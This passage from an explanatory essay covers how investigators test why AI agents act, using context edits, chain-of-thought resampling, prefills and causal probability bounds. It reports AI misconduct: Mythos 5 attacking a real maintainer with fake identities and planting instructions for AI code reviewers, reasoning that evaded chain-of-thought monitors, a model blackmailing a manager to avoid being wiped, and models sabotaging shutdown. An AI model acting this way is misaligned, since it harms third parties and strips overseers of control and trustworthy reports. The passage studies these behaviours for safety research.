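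The second reason is less conclusive than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, anyone looking for bad arguments would find them mainly on the side of "simulated", since bad arguments for a true conclusion attract less attention. A model that had spent much of its training in artificial exercises might also tend to conclude that situations are staged, whether or not that conclusion allowed it to act. Reversing the incentive would distinguish this habit from motivated reasoning. If the rules allowed the agent to act only on real accounts, a model with the habit would still argue that the maintainer was simulated, and would stop, while a motivated one would start finding reasons to think he was real.

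The way the answers changed is stronger evidence. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking him would help with the task, and its answers contained more invalid arguments. Nothing it had learned justified the change. A model that judged only the tool calls and results found that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 replays, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

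The researchers' other explanation is that alignment training taught Mythos 5 to give good answers to direct questions without teaching it to behave as well during long, hard tasks. This would account for the gap between the two branches, but not for the invalid arguments, which came from answers to direct questions. Motivated reasoning would account for the invalid arguments but not the gap. A model that has talked itself into believing nobody will be hurt has an excuse to attack, but the gap consists of cases where the model, when asked, says that somebody will be hurt. I think it's most natural to treat the gap and the invalid arguments as separate failures, as the study does, and neither is good evidence for the other.

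The question's suggestive wording is a weaker alternative explanation for why Mythos 5 produced more bad arguments than any other model, because all the models got the same question. Asking whether someone is real puts the idea of a fake person into a model's context, which may increase the number of bad arguments from every model.

Momentum is harder to dismiss. A model tends to continue in keeping with what it has already written, and every turn of an attack adds text that presents the attack as legitimate. That alone could make the model more and more likely to call the maintainer simulated, whether or not the conclusion was convenient. The clarifications partly test this, because those replays began with a summary containing several statements that the people were real. If Mythos 5 had only been staying consistent with its context, those statements should have made it less likely to call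 the people simulated, yet it drifted towards "simulated" anyway. However, the summary also contained the attack plan, and each new turn added more of the attack, so the result is some evidence for motivated reasoning but doesn't rule out momentum.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns it into written descriptions. For 103 (4%) of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions of rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions add little to the case because the tool's output can be false, and because the model was writing an argument for continuing, so they may only restate its text.

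Whatever its cause, the pattern can defeat oversight that relies on reading an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors that review chains of thought after a run, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### Anthropic's assessment of the AISI incident

On 23 October 2026, the day AISI released its study of the incident, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. It examines the attack on the maintainer in depth, then the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 had acted against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's verdict on the fake identities, "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgement concerns how the model treated other people, whereas AISI's charge of motivated reasoning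 concerns how the model reached its conclusions.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic considered the case about as serious as the PyPI incident, but thought Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because it had tried permitted methods first. In five of the eight other runs, the model expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

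Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved much better, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In AISI's 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models did so much more often.

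Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. In Anthropic's own simulation, described in September, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions roughly 30% of the time. The definitions of harm differ, but rates of 1% and 30% for the same model would lead to very different decisions about releasing it.

The agreement between the two groups is also weaker evidence than if they had worked apart. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, and the groups ran separate analyses, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings throughout. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, for further review.

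According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the October findings from the replays, recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks already under way almost never stopped. This fits the momentum effect in the PyPI case. The finding doesn't establish that recognising harm prevents an attack, because a cautious turn early in the reasoning could produce both the recognition and the restraint. To test whether the recognition itself makes a difference, investigators have to insert it into the model's reasoning and see what the model does next.

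## Changing the agent's own reasoning

A reasoning edit removes, replaces or inserts text in the model's chain of thought. Because it changes the stated reason itself, it is a more direct test than a context edit, which can test the reason only through the evidence behind it. A reasoning edit is also easier to get wrong, because the model writes everything that follows and can undo the change.

Suppose investigators delete "the policy allows 30 days" from the refund agent's reasoning and restart it. The policy is still in the context, so the agent will probably read it again and give the same reason in other words. If the refusal rate doesn't change, the investigators can't tell whether the reason was irrelevant or the agent had restored it. Inserting a sentence such as "maybe I should make an exception" can also fail, because the agent might ignore it.

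In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues ran influential early tests of this kind. They cut the model's chain of thought short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If further sentences no longer changed the answer, the model had presumably already settled on it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning to see whether the answer changed as a result. Cutting the reasoning short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models, as *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) recounts. But Lanham and colleagues cautioned that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning written before then can be unfaithful.

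A model can respond to an inserted mistake by reaching the right answer without mentioning it, by correcting it, or by building on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls these responses silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation, and takes a right answer as proof that the written reasoning didn't determine the output. That conclusion seems too strong for self-correction, since the model may have reached the right answer through the correction it wrote. Redundancy can also hide a step's influence. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on single steps had little effect, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

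### Removing a reason until it stays away

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such repetition. For each sentence in a chain of thought, they keep everything before it and resample that sentence and everything after it 100 times. Some of the new continuations begin with much the same sentence, and others begin with a different one. To tell them apart, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median.

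The importance of a sentence *S* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions of outcomes:

importance(*S*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) log( *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) )

Here *Q*(*a*) is the share of replays that end in outcome *a* when *S* is present, *P*(*a*) is the share when a different sentence replaces it, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

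Suppose that in another refund case the agent writes "this customer returns too much" and then refuses 82% of the time. When the investigators replace that sentence with a different one, the agent refuses in 76 of 100 replays. The sentence's importance is 0.76 × log(0.76/0.82) + 0.24 × log(0.24/0.18), or about 0.011. This low score may understate how much the reason matters, because the same reason reappears later in most of the replays.

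| Replays with a different sentence | Refusals | Divergence from 82% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 of 100 | 0.011 |
| Reason reappears later | 73 of 85 | |
| Reason never reappears | 3 of 15 | 0.91 |

The last row corresponds to a stricter measure that Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only replays in which nothing similar to the sentence appears at its original position or later. To get such replays, they resample, and if a similar sentence turns up later in the continuation, they resample again from there, repeating this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience.

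Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a blackmail scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an assistant that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that a manager named Kyle will wipe and replace it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. For each of four open models, they took 20 chains of thought that had led to blackmail and ran 100 replays per sentence. A grader sorted the outcomes into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, forming a plan, or self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

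Every type of sentence had roughly the same importance on the simple measure, but on the stricter one, self-preservation sentences had divergences of only about 0.001 to 0.003, and sentences that formed the plan scored higher. Self-preservation was also the easiest idea to remove, lasting only about one to four rounds.

For the refund agent, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would mean a change of two or three percentage points in its 82% refusal rate. Two batches of 100 replays with the same true rate would show a divergence of about 0.01 on average by chance, so a divergence this small can't be distinguished from no effect.

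This is good evidence against the most obvious reading of the transcripts, which is that the model resorts to blackmail because it has written that it must survive. It doesn't show that the threat of being wiped played no part. Deleting "my primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the context, and a plan to threaten Kyle unless he cancels the wipe includes the same aim. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models have a drive to preserve themselves. They suggest that the sentences are rationalisations after the fact. But a sentence with no effect of its own could also accurately report a motive that influences the model in some other way. Editing the context would test the motive more directly, for example by removing the planned wipe from the emails while keeping the affair.

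The higher score for plan sentences helps to show where the model commits to a plan, but it is little evidence of why. When the deleted sentence proposes threatening Kyle, the stricter measure keeps only replays in which no similar proposal ever appears. In most of those replays the model found another plan, so few of them could end in blackmail.

The same selection could mislead the refund shop. In the 15 replays without the reason, the agent may have noticed early on that the customer had been loyal for ten years. That thought could have both kept the reason from appearing and led to the refund.

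### Objections to the measure

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that a KL divergence can't show whether a sentence made the action more or less likely. They also object that it counts shifts between outcomes that don't matter to the question, such as from accepting the shutdown to protesting against it. The second objection doesn't weaken the evidence against self-preservation as a cause. Merging the six outcomes into two, blackmail and everything else, can't increase the divergence, so if it is tiny across all six, it must be at least as small across the two.

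Their other objection concerns points where the model almost always writes the same thing. If 97 of 100 replays repeat the original idea, the estimate depends on the remaining three. More replays would help, so an investigator who sees an importance score should ask how many replays it is based on.

Du and colleagues propose measuring a step's advantage instead:

advantage(*S*) = rate after *S* − rate just before *S*

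The rate is the share of replays that end as the original run did. In one geometry problem, a model paused twice to look for its own mistake, in nearly the same words. The first pause left the chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. In a small Qwen model's solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Other models tried to identify these steps by reading the text, but did far worse than noise in the data could explain, which is a good reason to run the replays.

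If an agent always gives the same decisive reason, that reason's advantage is zero, because the rate just before it already reflects its effect. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know which steps moved the model away from what it would have done anyway. The limitation matters in incident work, where an investigator who wants to know whether the agent needed the reason has to remove it.

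All these measures require a lot of computation. At 100 replays per sentence, a chain of 50 sentences takes 5,000 replays, not counting any repeated removal. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for not showing which later parts of the reasoning depend on which earlier ones, and proposes a method that does.

### Sentences the model would not have written

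An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if it couldn't. Macar and colleagues compared the two by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

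The off-policy sentences had little effect on the final rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had larger effects, and eliminated blackmail altogether in some cases. Random insertion points gave similar results, as did a second scenario about whistleblowing. But the order partly reversed in mathematics problems, as the immediate reactions show:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
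|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. But off-policy sentences shifted the models' plans almost as often, so many of those shifts probably didn't last. In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues explain that text from outside the model's usual distribution triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites it. They suspect that mathematics is different because a correction there depends less on the surrounding text.

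A model's output probabilities depend only on the text in its context, not on who wrote it. Any advantage of on-policy sentences must therefore come from their wording, which differed in more than style. The experiment partly compares specific remarks with vague ones. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could follow almost anything. The resampled sentences were also selected only loosely by meaning. One of them, "Is there an action required for that?", was in the group about consequences but was only about whether an email needed a response.

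Investigators can still follow its advice by choosing from sentences the model itself produces at the fork point. If several hundred samples contain nothing like the thought they want to insert, the agent was unlikely to have had that thought on its own.

Newer models may resist an inserted thought even when it is fluent and relevant. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models trivial questions on which they had stable preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They used a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's next output for it to continue. When the prefill contained reasoning for the opposite choice, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. In about half of those cases, it didn't identify the reasoning as inserted when asked afterwards. (For closed models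 like this one, the researchers imitated a reasoning block inside the visible answer, which may not work in quite the same way.)

Awkward style mainly affected whether models recognized that the inserted text was not their own, while a clash with their preferences mainly affected whether they abandoned it. Polishing the style of an inserted reason may therefore not make an agent follow it. If the agent drops the reason, investigators may learn more about the strength of its existing preference than about the reason.

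The evidence that models notice edits is mixed. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four open models that someone might have edited their reasoning. The models detected edits only slightly better than chance, and often no better, even when half the chain was missing. But they did well at locating a single inserted step if it was irrelevant to the problem.

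A model sometimes appears to recognize altered text when it is responding to a flaw in the setup. Wang and colleagues found that their software had inserted hidden formatting tags into some messages, and that Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the earlier turns in a set of coding tasks, including most of the successful ones it had written. Investigators should check the raw text that reaches the model, and shouldn't treat "I didn't write that" as proof that the model detected a change.

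### What a forced belief can show

Anthropic used prefills to test the internal research model's decision to stop attacking a real company. It repeated the replays that produced the 5.5% baseline, but began the model's reasoning with a statement Anthropic had chosen.

| Opening of the model's reasoning | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| States that the situation is real | 100% |
| Neutral statement | 14% |
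| No prefill | 5.5% |
| States that the internet is simulated | 0% |

For this model, at this point in the run, a clear statement that the target was real was enough to stop the attack. The neutral statement's effect was far too small to explain the 100%. This partly answers a question that XenoSpectrum's summary left open, which is whether recognition itself prevents harm or only accompanies it.

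The result shows how the belief could affect the model's actions if the model held it, but not whether it affected the original run. A prefill of "this customer is a thief" might make the refund agent refuse every time, but that belief can't explain the agent's original decision if the agent didn't hold it then.

The rates give a rough upper limit on how often the belief was present. If the model always stops after firmly stating that the company is real, and its own statements have the same effect as inserted ones, then it made such a statement in at most 5.5% of the unedited replays. The model could evidently act on the belief but rarely formed it on its own, even when it saw a real company's name. Anthropic likewise concludes that the model stopped reliably only when the statement was inserted into its reasoning.

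The opposite prefill, which stated that the internet was simulated, is less informative because the stopping rate was already low. It fell from 5.5% to 0%. The model might have been continuing because it already believed in the simulation, or because it was trying to finish the task and would have used any excuse. To test which, investigators could take unedited replays in which the model writes that the internet is simulated, delete that idea each time it returns until it no longer does, and count how many of the replays then stop. They would also have to check that the model doesn't replace it with another excuse.

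### Moving reasoning into a different context

Investigators can also take reasoning that the model wrote in one context and place it in another. Macar and colleagues did this to study influences that a model never mentions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and inserted the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, resampling the rest 100 times at each length.

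The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted into a prompt without the hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at a single sentence. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was also 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint present. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider.

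A later replication, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, removed duplicate questions from the data and tried the same reasoning on two smaller models. On the 28 questions common to both analyses, the full transplant had raised the original model's rate of hinted answers from 30% to 99%. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 29% to 93% and Qwen3-1.7B from 31% to 77% on a slightly larger set. But correct reasoning written without a hint moved the smaller models towards the correct answer about as strongly. When Qwen3-1.7B resisted a transplant, it was generally because the reasoning conflicted with the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer was right.

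Much of the effect may therefore come from models finishing an argument they have been given. The experiment lacks a control using reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Such reasoning must exist, since the model gave that answer about 30% of the time without one. If transplanting it raised the rate just as gradually, the shape of the curve would not be evidence of anything specific to hints. The transplant would still show that the text alone can carry the influence.

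Du and colleagues got a seemingly contrary result with a similar hint. Without it, 58% of a small Qwen model's responses to moral questions contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. With the hint, only 15% did, because the answer was usually settled from the start. The models and questions were different, but another important difference is that Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt throughout. Every replay could use it directly, so the reasoning had little left to contribute. In the transplants, the hint could influence the answer only through the reasoning.

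An unstated influence can also act through stated reasons that do affect the decision. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name. Comparing names associated with Black women and white men, they estimated that 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision came through which sentences appeared in the reasoning. That estimate comes from a statistical model of the unedited runs and was significant for only five of eight résumés. But it shows how a reason such as "overqualified" could lower a candidate's chances and still mislead an investigator, if it appears in the reasoning more often for some names than for others. Removing the reason would show that it affected the decision, but the investigator would have to change the name to see whether the name had made that reason more likely to appear.

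### When the action follows the text

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found a case in which agents followed transplanted reasoning even though it contradicted the evidence in their context. The agents, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had the model write its reasoning for each history, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

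| Number of pairs in which the agent moves the file | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| File locked, own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning written for the unlocked file | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked, own reasoning | 45 | 41 |

When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed the action in at most two pairs. The agent moved the file almost as often when the history plainly showed it was locked as when it was unlocked. In these tests the model always chose its most probable next word, so the counts compare different pairs and don't measure how much one decision would vary.

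In a harder version, an event reversed the lock before the decision, so the agent had to work out the new state. Qwen3-8B again followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 under its own reasoning. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs under the swapped reasoning and 7 under its own.

Mouseli and Moayedi swapped whole chains of thought, including the conclusion about what to do, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the blackmail study, where removing a stated reason changed almost nothing. When they edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair, which is much closer to the blackmail result. In both studies, changing a premise had little effect once the agent had a plan or could easily form it again, while the plan itself was closely tied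 to the action.

The agents also differ in how much they depend on reasoning. The file agents needed it to apply the rule reliably. On a separate set of saved decisions, Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete files broke the lock rule 49% of the time without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help, and an accurate table of the locks lowered the rate only to 32%. Alex, by contrast, could find everything relevant to blackmail in the emails, and the statement "my primary goal is survival" involved no further inference.

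In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the researchers combined prompts from one decision with reasoning from another that had led to a different action, using 396 pairs. The reasoning substantially influenced the model's choice, but less when the model already strongly preferred an action. (A reason may also seem to have no effect because another is enough by itself.) The model's preference can partly form before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could sometimes predict from a model's internal activity, before it had produced any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and task, and the model's reasoning often justified the new choice.

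These findings suggest testing the reason and the plan separately when investigating an incident. For the refund agent, investigators could first delete the reason, "the policy allows 30 days", before any plan has formed. They could then keep the reason but replace the plan, "so I'll decline", with "so I'll ask a manager". If only the second edit changes the outcome, the agent followed its plan, but the stated reason probably didn't lead to it.

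Testers should usually edit the agent's reasoning for its current decision. Mouseli and Moayedi found that in eight-turn runs, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it didn't reason and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned. Keeping its earlier reasoning in the context helped only a little in those runs. Over sixteen turns it helped more, lowering the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, so earlier reasoning may matter even more in a run of 1,900 actions.

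Training can also change how readily a model follows reasoning it is given. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), a model chose between two actions in a simulated household after reading a plausible but wrong argument for one of them. The original model followed the argument in 81.75% of 400 cases, and a version trained to judge actions followed it in 28.25%. Investigators can measure this tendency in the model from the incident before relying on a reasoning edit, by inserting arguments for harmless actions at the same fork point.

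## What a changed or unchanged outcome proves about the reason

An edit lets investigators compare how often the outcome occurs with the reason and without it. They then have to decide what the two rates show, and "the agent refused because of the flag" can mean several things.

### Three claims about one reason

An agent's claim that it refused because of a flag can mean that the flag makes refusals more common in similar cases. Comparing the refusal rates with and without the flag tests this directly. Removing the flag lowered the refund agent's refusals from 80 in 100 to 15 in 100, so the flag's average effect is large.

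The agent's stated reason can mean that this particular refusal would not have happened without the flag. The average effect can't show whether that is true, because the agent still refused 15 times in 100 without the flag, and the recorded run might have been one that would have ended in refusal anyway. The refusal rates with and without the flag limit how likely that is, but usually don't give an exact probability.

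If removing the flag changes the outcome, it can also mean that the flag was enough on its own. To test this, investigators keep the flag and remove the agent's other grounds for refusing. With the window extended to 60 days, the agent refused 78 times in 100, so the flag was usually enough without the policy. With the expired 30-day window and no flag, the agent refused only 15 times.

A reason can be enough to produce an action without being necessary, if another reason would have led to the same action. A necessary reason may produce the action only in combination with something else.

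### How often the action depended on the reason

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much two rates reveal about individual cases. Their probability of necessity (PN) concerns cases in which both the factor and the outcome occurred, and is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the factor. Their probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns cases with neither, and is the chance that adding the factor would have produced the outcome. (PS leaves everything else in place, so it is a weaker test than removing the agent's other reasons.)

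If the investigator decides which replays get the edit, the two groups differ only in the edit and in chance. Writing *p*₁ for the rate of the action with the factor and *p*₀ for the rate without it, the bounds are

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

Nobody can narrow Tian and Pearl's bounds without further data or assumptions, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) still starts from them.

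Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's site in 68.7% of unedited replays and in 22.9% of replays with a banner denying access. The factor is the absence of the banner, and the lower bound on its probability of necessity (PN) is (68.7 − 22.9) / 68.7, or two thirds. In at least two thirds of the unedited replays where the model acted, it would have refrained if it had seen the banner. The upper bound is 100%.

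There is a range because the observed rates don't show what each run would do both with the banner and without it. Suppose there are 48 runs. Two quite different populations of runs would fit those rates.

| What the run would do | Banner never provokes an attack | Banner provokes some attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Act either way | 11 | 0 |
| Act only without the banner | 22 | 33 |
| Act only with the banner | 0 | 11 |
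| Refrain either way | 15 | 4 |

In both columns, 33 runs act without the banner and 11 act with it. The banner would have stopped 22 of the 33 in the first column and all 33 in the second. In the second column, then, the banner provokes 11 runs that would not otherwise have acted. That is odd but possible in a hacking exercise, where a notice denying access might suggest that there is something worth finding behind it. If investigators assume that the banner never provokes an attack, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PN is exactly two thirds. Without that assumption, two thirds is still the lower bound.

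With 48 replays per condition, the 95% interval for this lower bound runs from about 42% to 81%. The more serious actions alone fell from 20.8% of replays to 2.1%, which gives a lower bound of 90%, but those percentages represent only ten replays and one, and the interval starts near 25%. The bounds on PS are 59% and 89%, so most of the runs that refrained after seeing the banner would have acted without it.

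According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a party responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of harm. Doubling the risk puts the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) at one half, which matches the legal standard of "more probable than not". Opus 4.7's rate was three times as high without the banner. A ratio below two would not show that PN is below one half, because PN can be well above its lower bound.

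These formulas need more care when the factor is a sentence that the model chose to write. Suppose the refund agent writes "she returns too much" in 50 of 100 unedited replays, and refuses the refund in 45 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. Treating the sentence as if the investigators had assigned it gives a lower bound of (90 − 20) / 90, or 78%. That bound may not hold, because the agent may write the sentence mainly when its earlier reasoning already favors refusal.

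The investigators keep the sentence out of every replay and count 35 refusals. Ten of these come from runs that would not have contained the sentence anyway, so the other 25 come from the 50 runs that would have. Of the 45 runs that contained the sentence and ended in refusal, between 20 and 25 would therefore not have ended in refusal without it. This puts the probability of necessity (PN) between 44% and 56%, well below the first estimate. Combining experimental and observational data can also raise the estimate. In Tian and Pearl's invented example of a lawsuit over a drug, the experiment alone gives a lower bound of 12.5%, and adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises that bound to 100%.

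### When the rate stays the same

An unchanged rate limits necessity much more when the action is common. Extending the refund window lowered refusals only from 80 to 78, so the upper bound on PN is 22/80. This means at most about 28% of the refusals depended on the window, before allowing for sampling error. Mythos 5 left its sandbox in about 45% of replays whether or not the evidence suggested a real internet, so the bounds there run from 0% to 100%. In theory, the evidence could have stopped every run that would otherwise have acted and provoked the same number of others. That would be a remarkable coincidence, but the rates alone can't rule it out. Ruling it out requires assuming that evidence of a real target never provokes an attack, in which case an unchanged rate means the evidence stopped none.

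A reason may have contributed to an agent's actions even when few of them depended on it. Suppose another customer wants to return a coat after 45 days, and the order record says "final sale". The agent cites the 30-day window and refuses in 90 of 100 replays. Extending the window to 60 days still leaves 88 refusals. A paired edit helps explain why by removing each reason for refusing separately, then both together.

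| What decides the refusal | Window extended | "Final sale" removed | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the "final sale" label | 88 | 8 | 6 |
| Either the window or the label | 88 | 87 | 6 |
| Something else, or the agent disbelieves the extension | 88 | 87 | 86 |

The first edit gives 88 refusals in every row. In the top row, the stated reason made no difference. In the middle row, the outcome is overdetermined: either ground is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. An investigator who tried only single edits in that row would wrongly dismiss both grounds.

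In the bottom row, an agent that dismisses the 60-day figure as a typo needs stronger evidence, such as the same figure in the shop's standing instructions. Mythos 5 was harder to classify because it often acknowledged that its target might be real and continued anyway, until Anthropic added a line that removed any doubt. If the refund agent plainly accepts the extension and still refuses after both edits, the refusal has another cause.

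The result in the middle row can also occur when a second reason takes effect only after the edit. Suppose the label is on a separate product page, which the agent opens only when the window would allow a refund. The label was never in the recorded context, so it can't have contributed to the recorded refusal, which the window caused. After the edit, the agent would open the page and refuse because of the label. The rates are the same as when both grounds were present from the start, so investigators have to check the transcript to see what the agent had read when it decided.

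*Causal Agent Replay* divides an effect between interacting steps using the Shapley value, which is the average of what each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be restored. In the middle row, restoring the 30-day window raises refusals from 6 to 87 if the label is absent, and from 88 to 90 if it is present. The window's share is the average of these two increases, 41.5 points, and the label's share is 42.5. Shah tested the method on an artificial case in which the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave the steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the correct total, 0.91.

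However, an even split doesn't show whether both grounds are needed or either is enough. If each ground alone produced only 8 refusals and the two together produced 90, both would be needed, yet the shares would be 42 points each, almost the same as in the coat example, where either ground is enough. Investigators who publish Shapley values should therefore also publish the four underlying rates.

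### When the rate changes for another reason

A large change in the outcome can also mislead, because the model may treat an edit as an order, a warning or a sign that someone is testing it. Research on shutdown shows how hard it is to separate these effects from a motive. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested whether unclear instructions could explain the sabotage instead.

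In the test, a model requests maths problems one at a time and must submit its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that request. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of the test.

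| Version | Complies at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Model told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same instruction, but told it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the answers are submitted, original instructions | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

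The third version cut non-compliance from 16% under the second to none in 1,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. By Tian and Pearl's formula, at least 98% of the non-compliant runs would have complied under the clearer instructions. That is about as strong as a necessity result gets, but it concerns the missing instruction and doesn't identify the motive that the instruction overcame. An early commenter on the post made this objection, arguing that the model may well have reasoned that shutdown would hinder its goal but cared more about obeying. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and wanting to finish the assigned task were enough to explain the results, though a more general drive could also exist.

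The clearer instructions also changed two things at once. They set the priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes made no request, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Part of the 16% was therefore due to misunderstanding rather than resistance.

The threat to wipe the model was a limited test of a survival motive. Compliance was already at 100% under a very firm order, so a weak motive would have had little chance to show. Repeating the threat under the instructions that had produced 84% compliance would have left room for compliance to fall.

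The last version in the table is better evidence because it removes the conflict without giving a firmer order. A model that valued survival for its own sake should still have resisted sometimes, but all three models complied, as they would if they had avoided shutdown only to finish the task. The result therefore counts against survival as an end in itself, but not against survival as a means to finish the work. An edit saying that the answers would be saved automatically could test the second motive, since it would make shutdown disrupt the task less without adding an order.

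The outcome is harder to interpret when the model suspects a test. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the first version and 89% in the second. If a model treats the notice as a puzzle, a clearer instruction may work because it tells the model there is no puzzle, whatever the model's attitude to being shut down.

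The wording and placement of an edit also affect the outcome. Palisade's clarifications did not eliminate shutdown resistance, and when Google DeepMind tried them in its environment, they worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Testing several wordings of the same edit, in more than one place in the context, would show how much of an effect comes from the idea and how much from its presentation.

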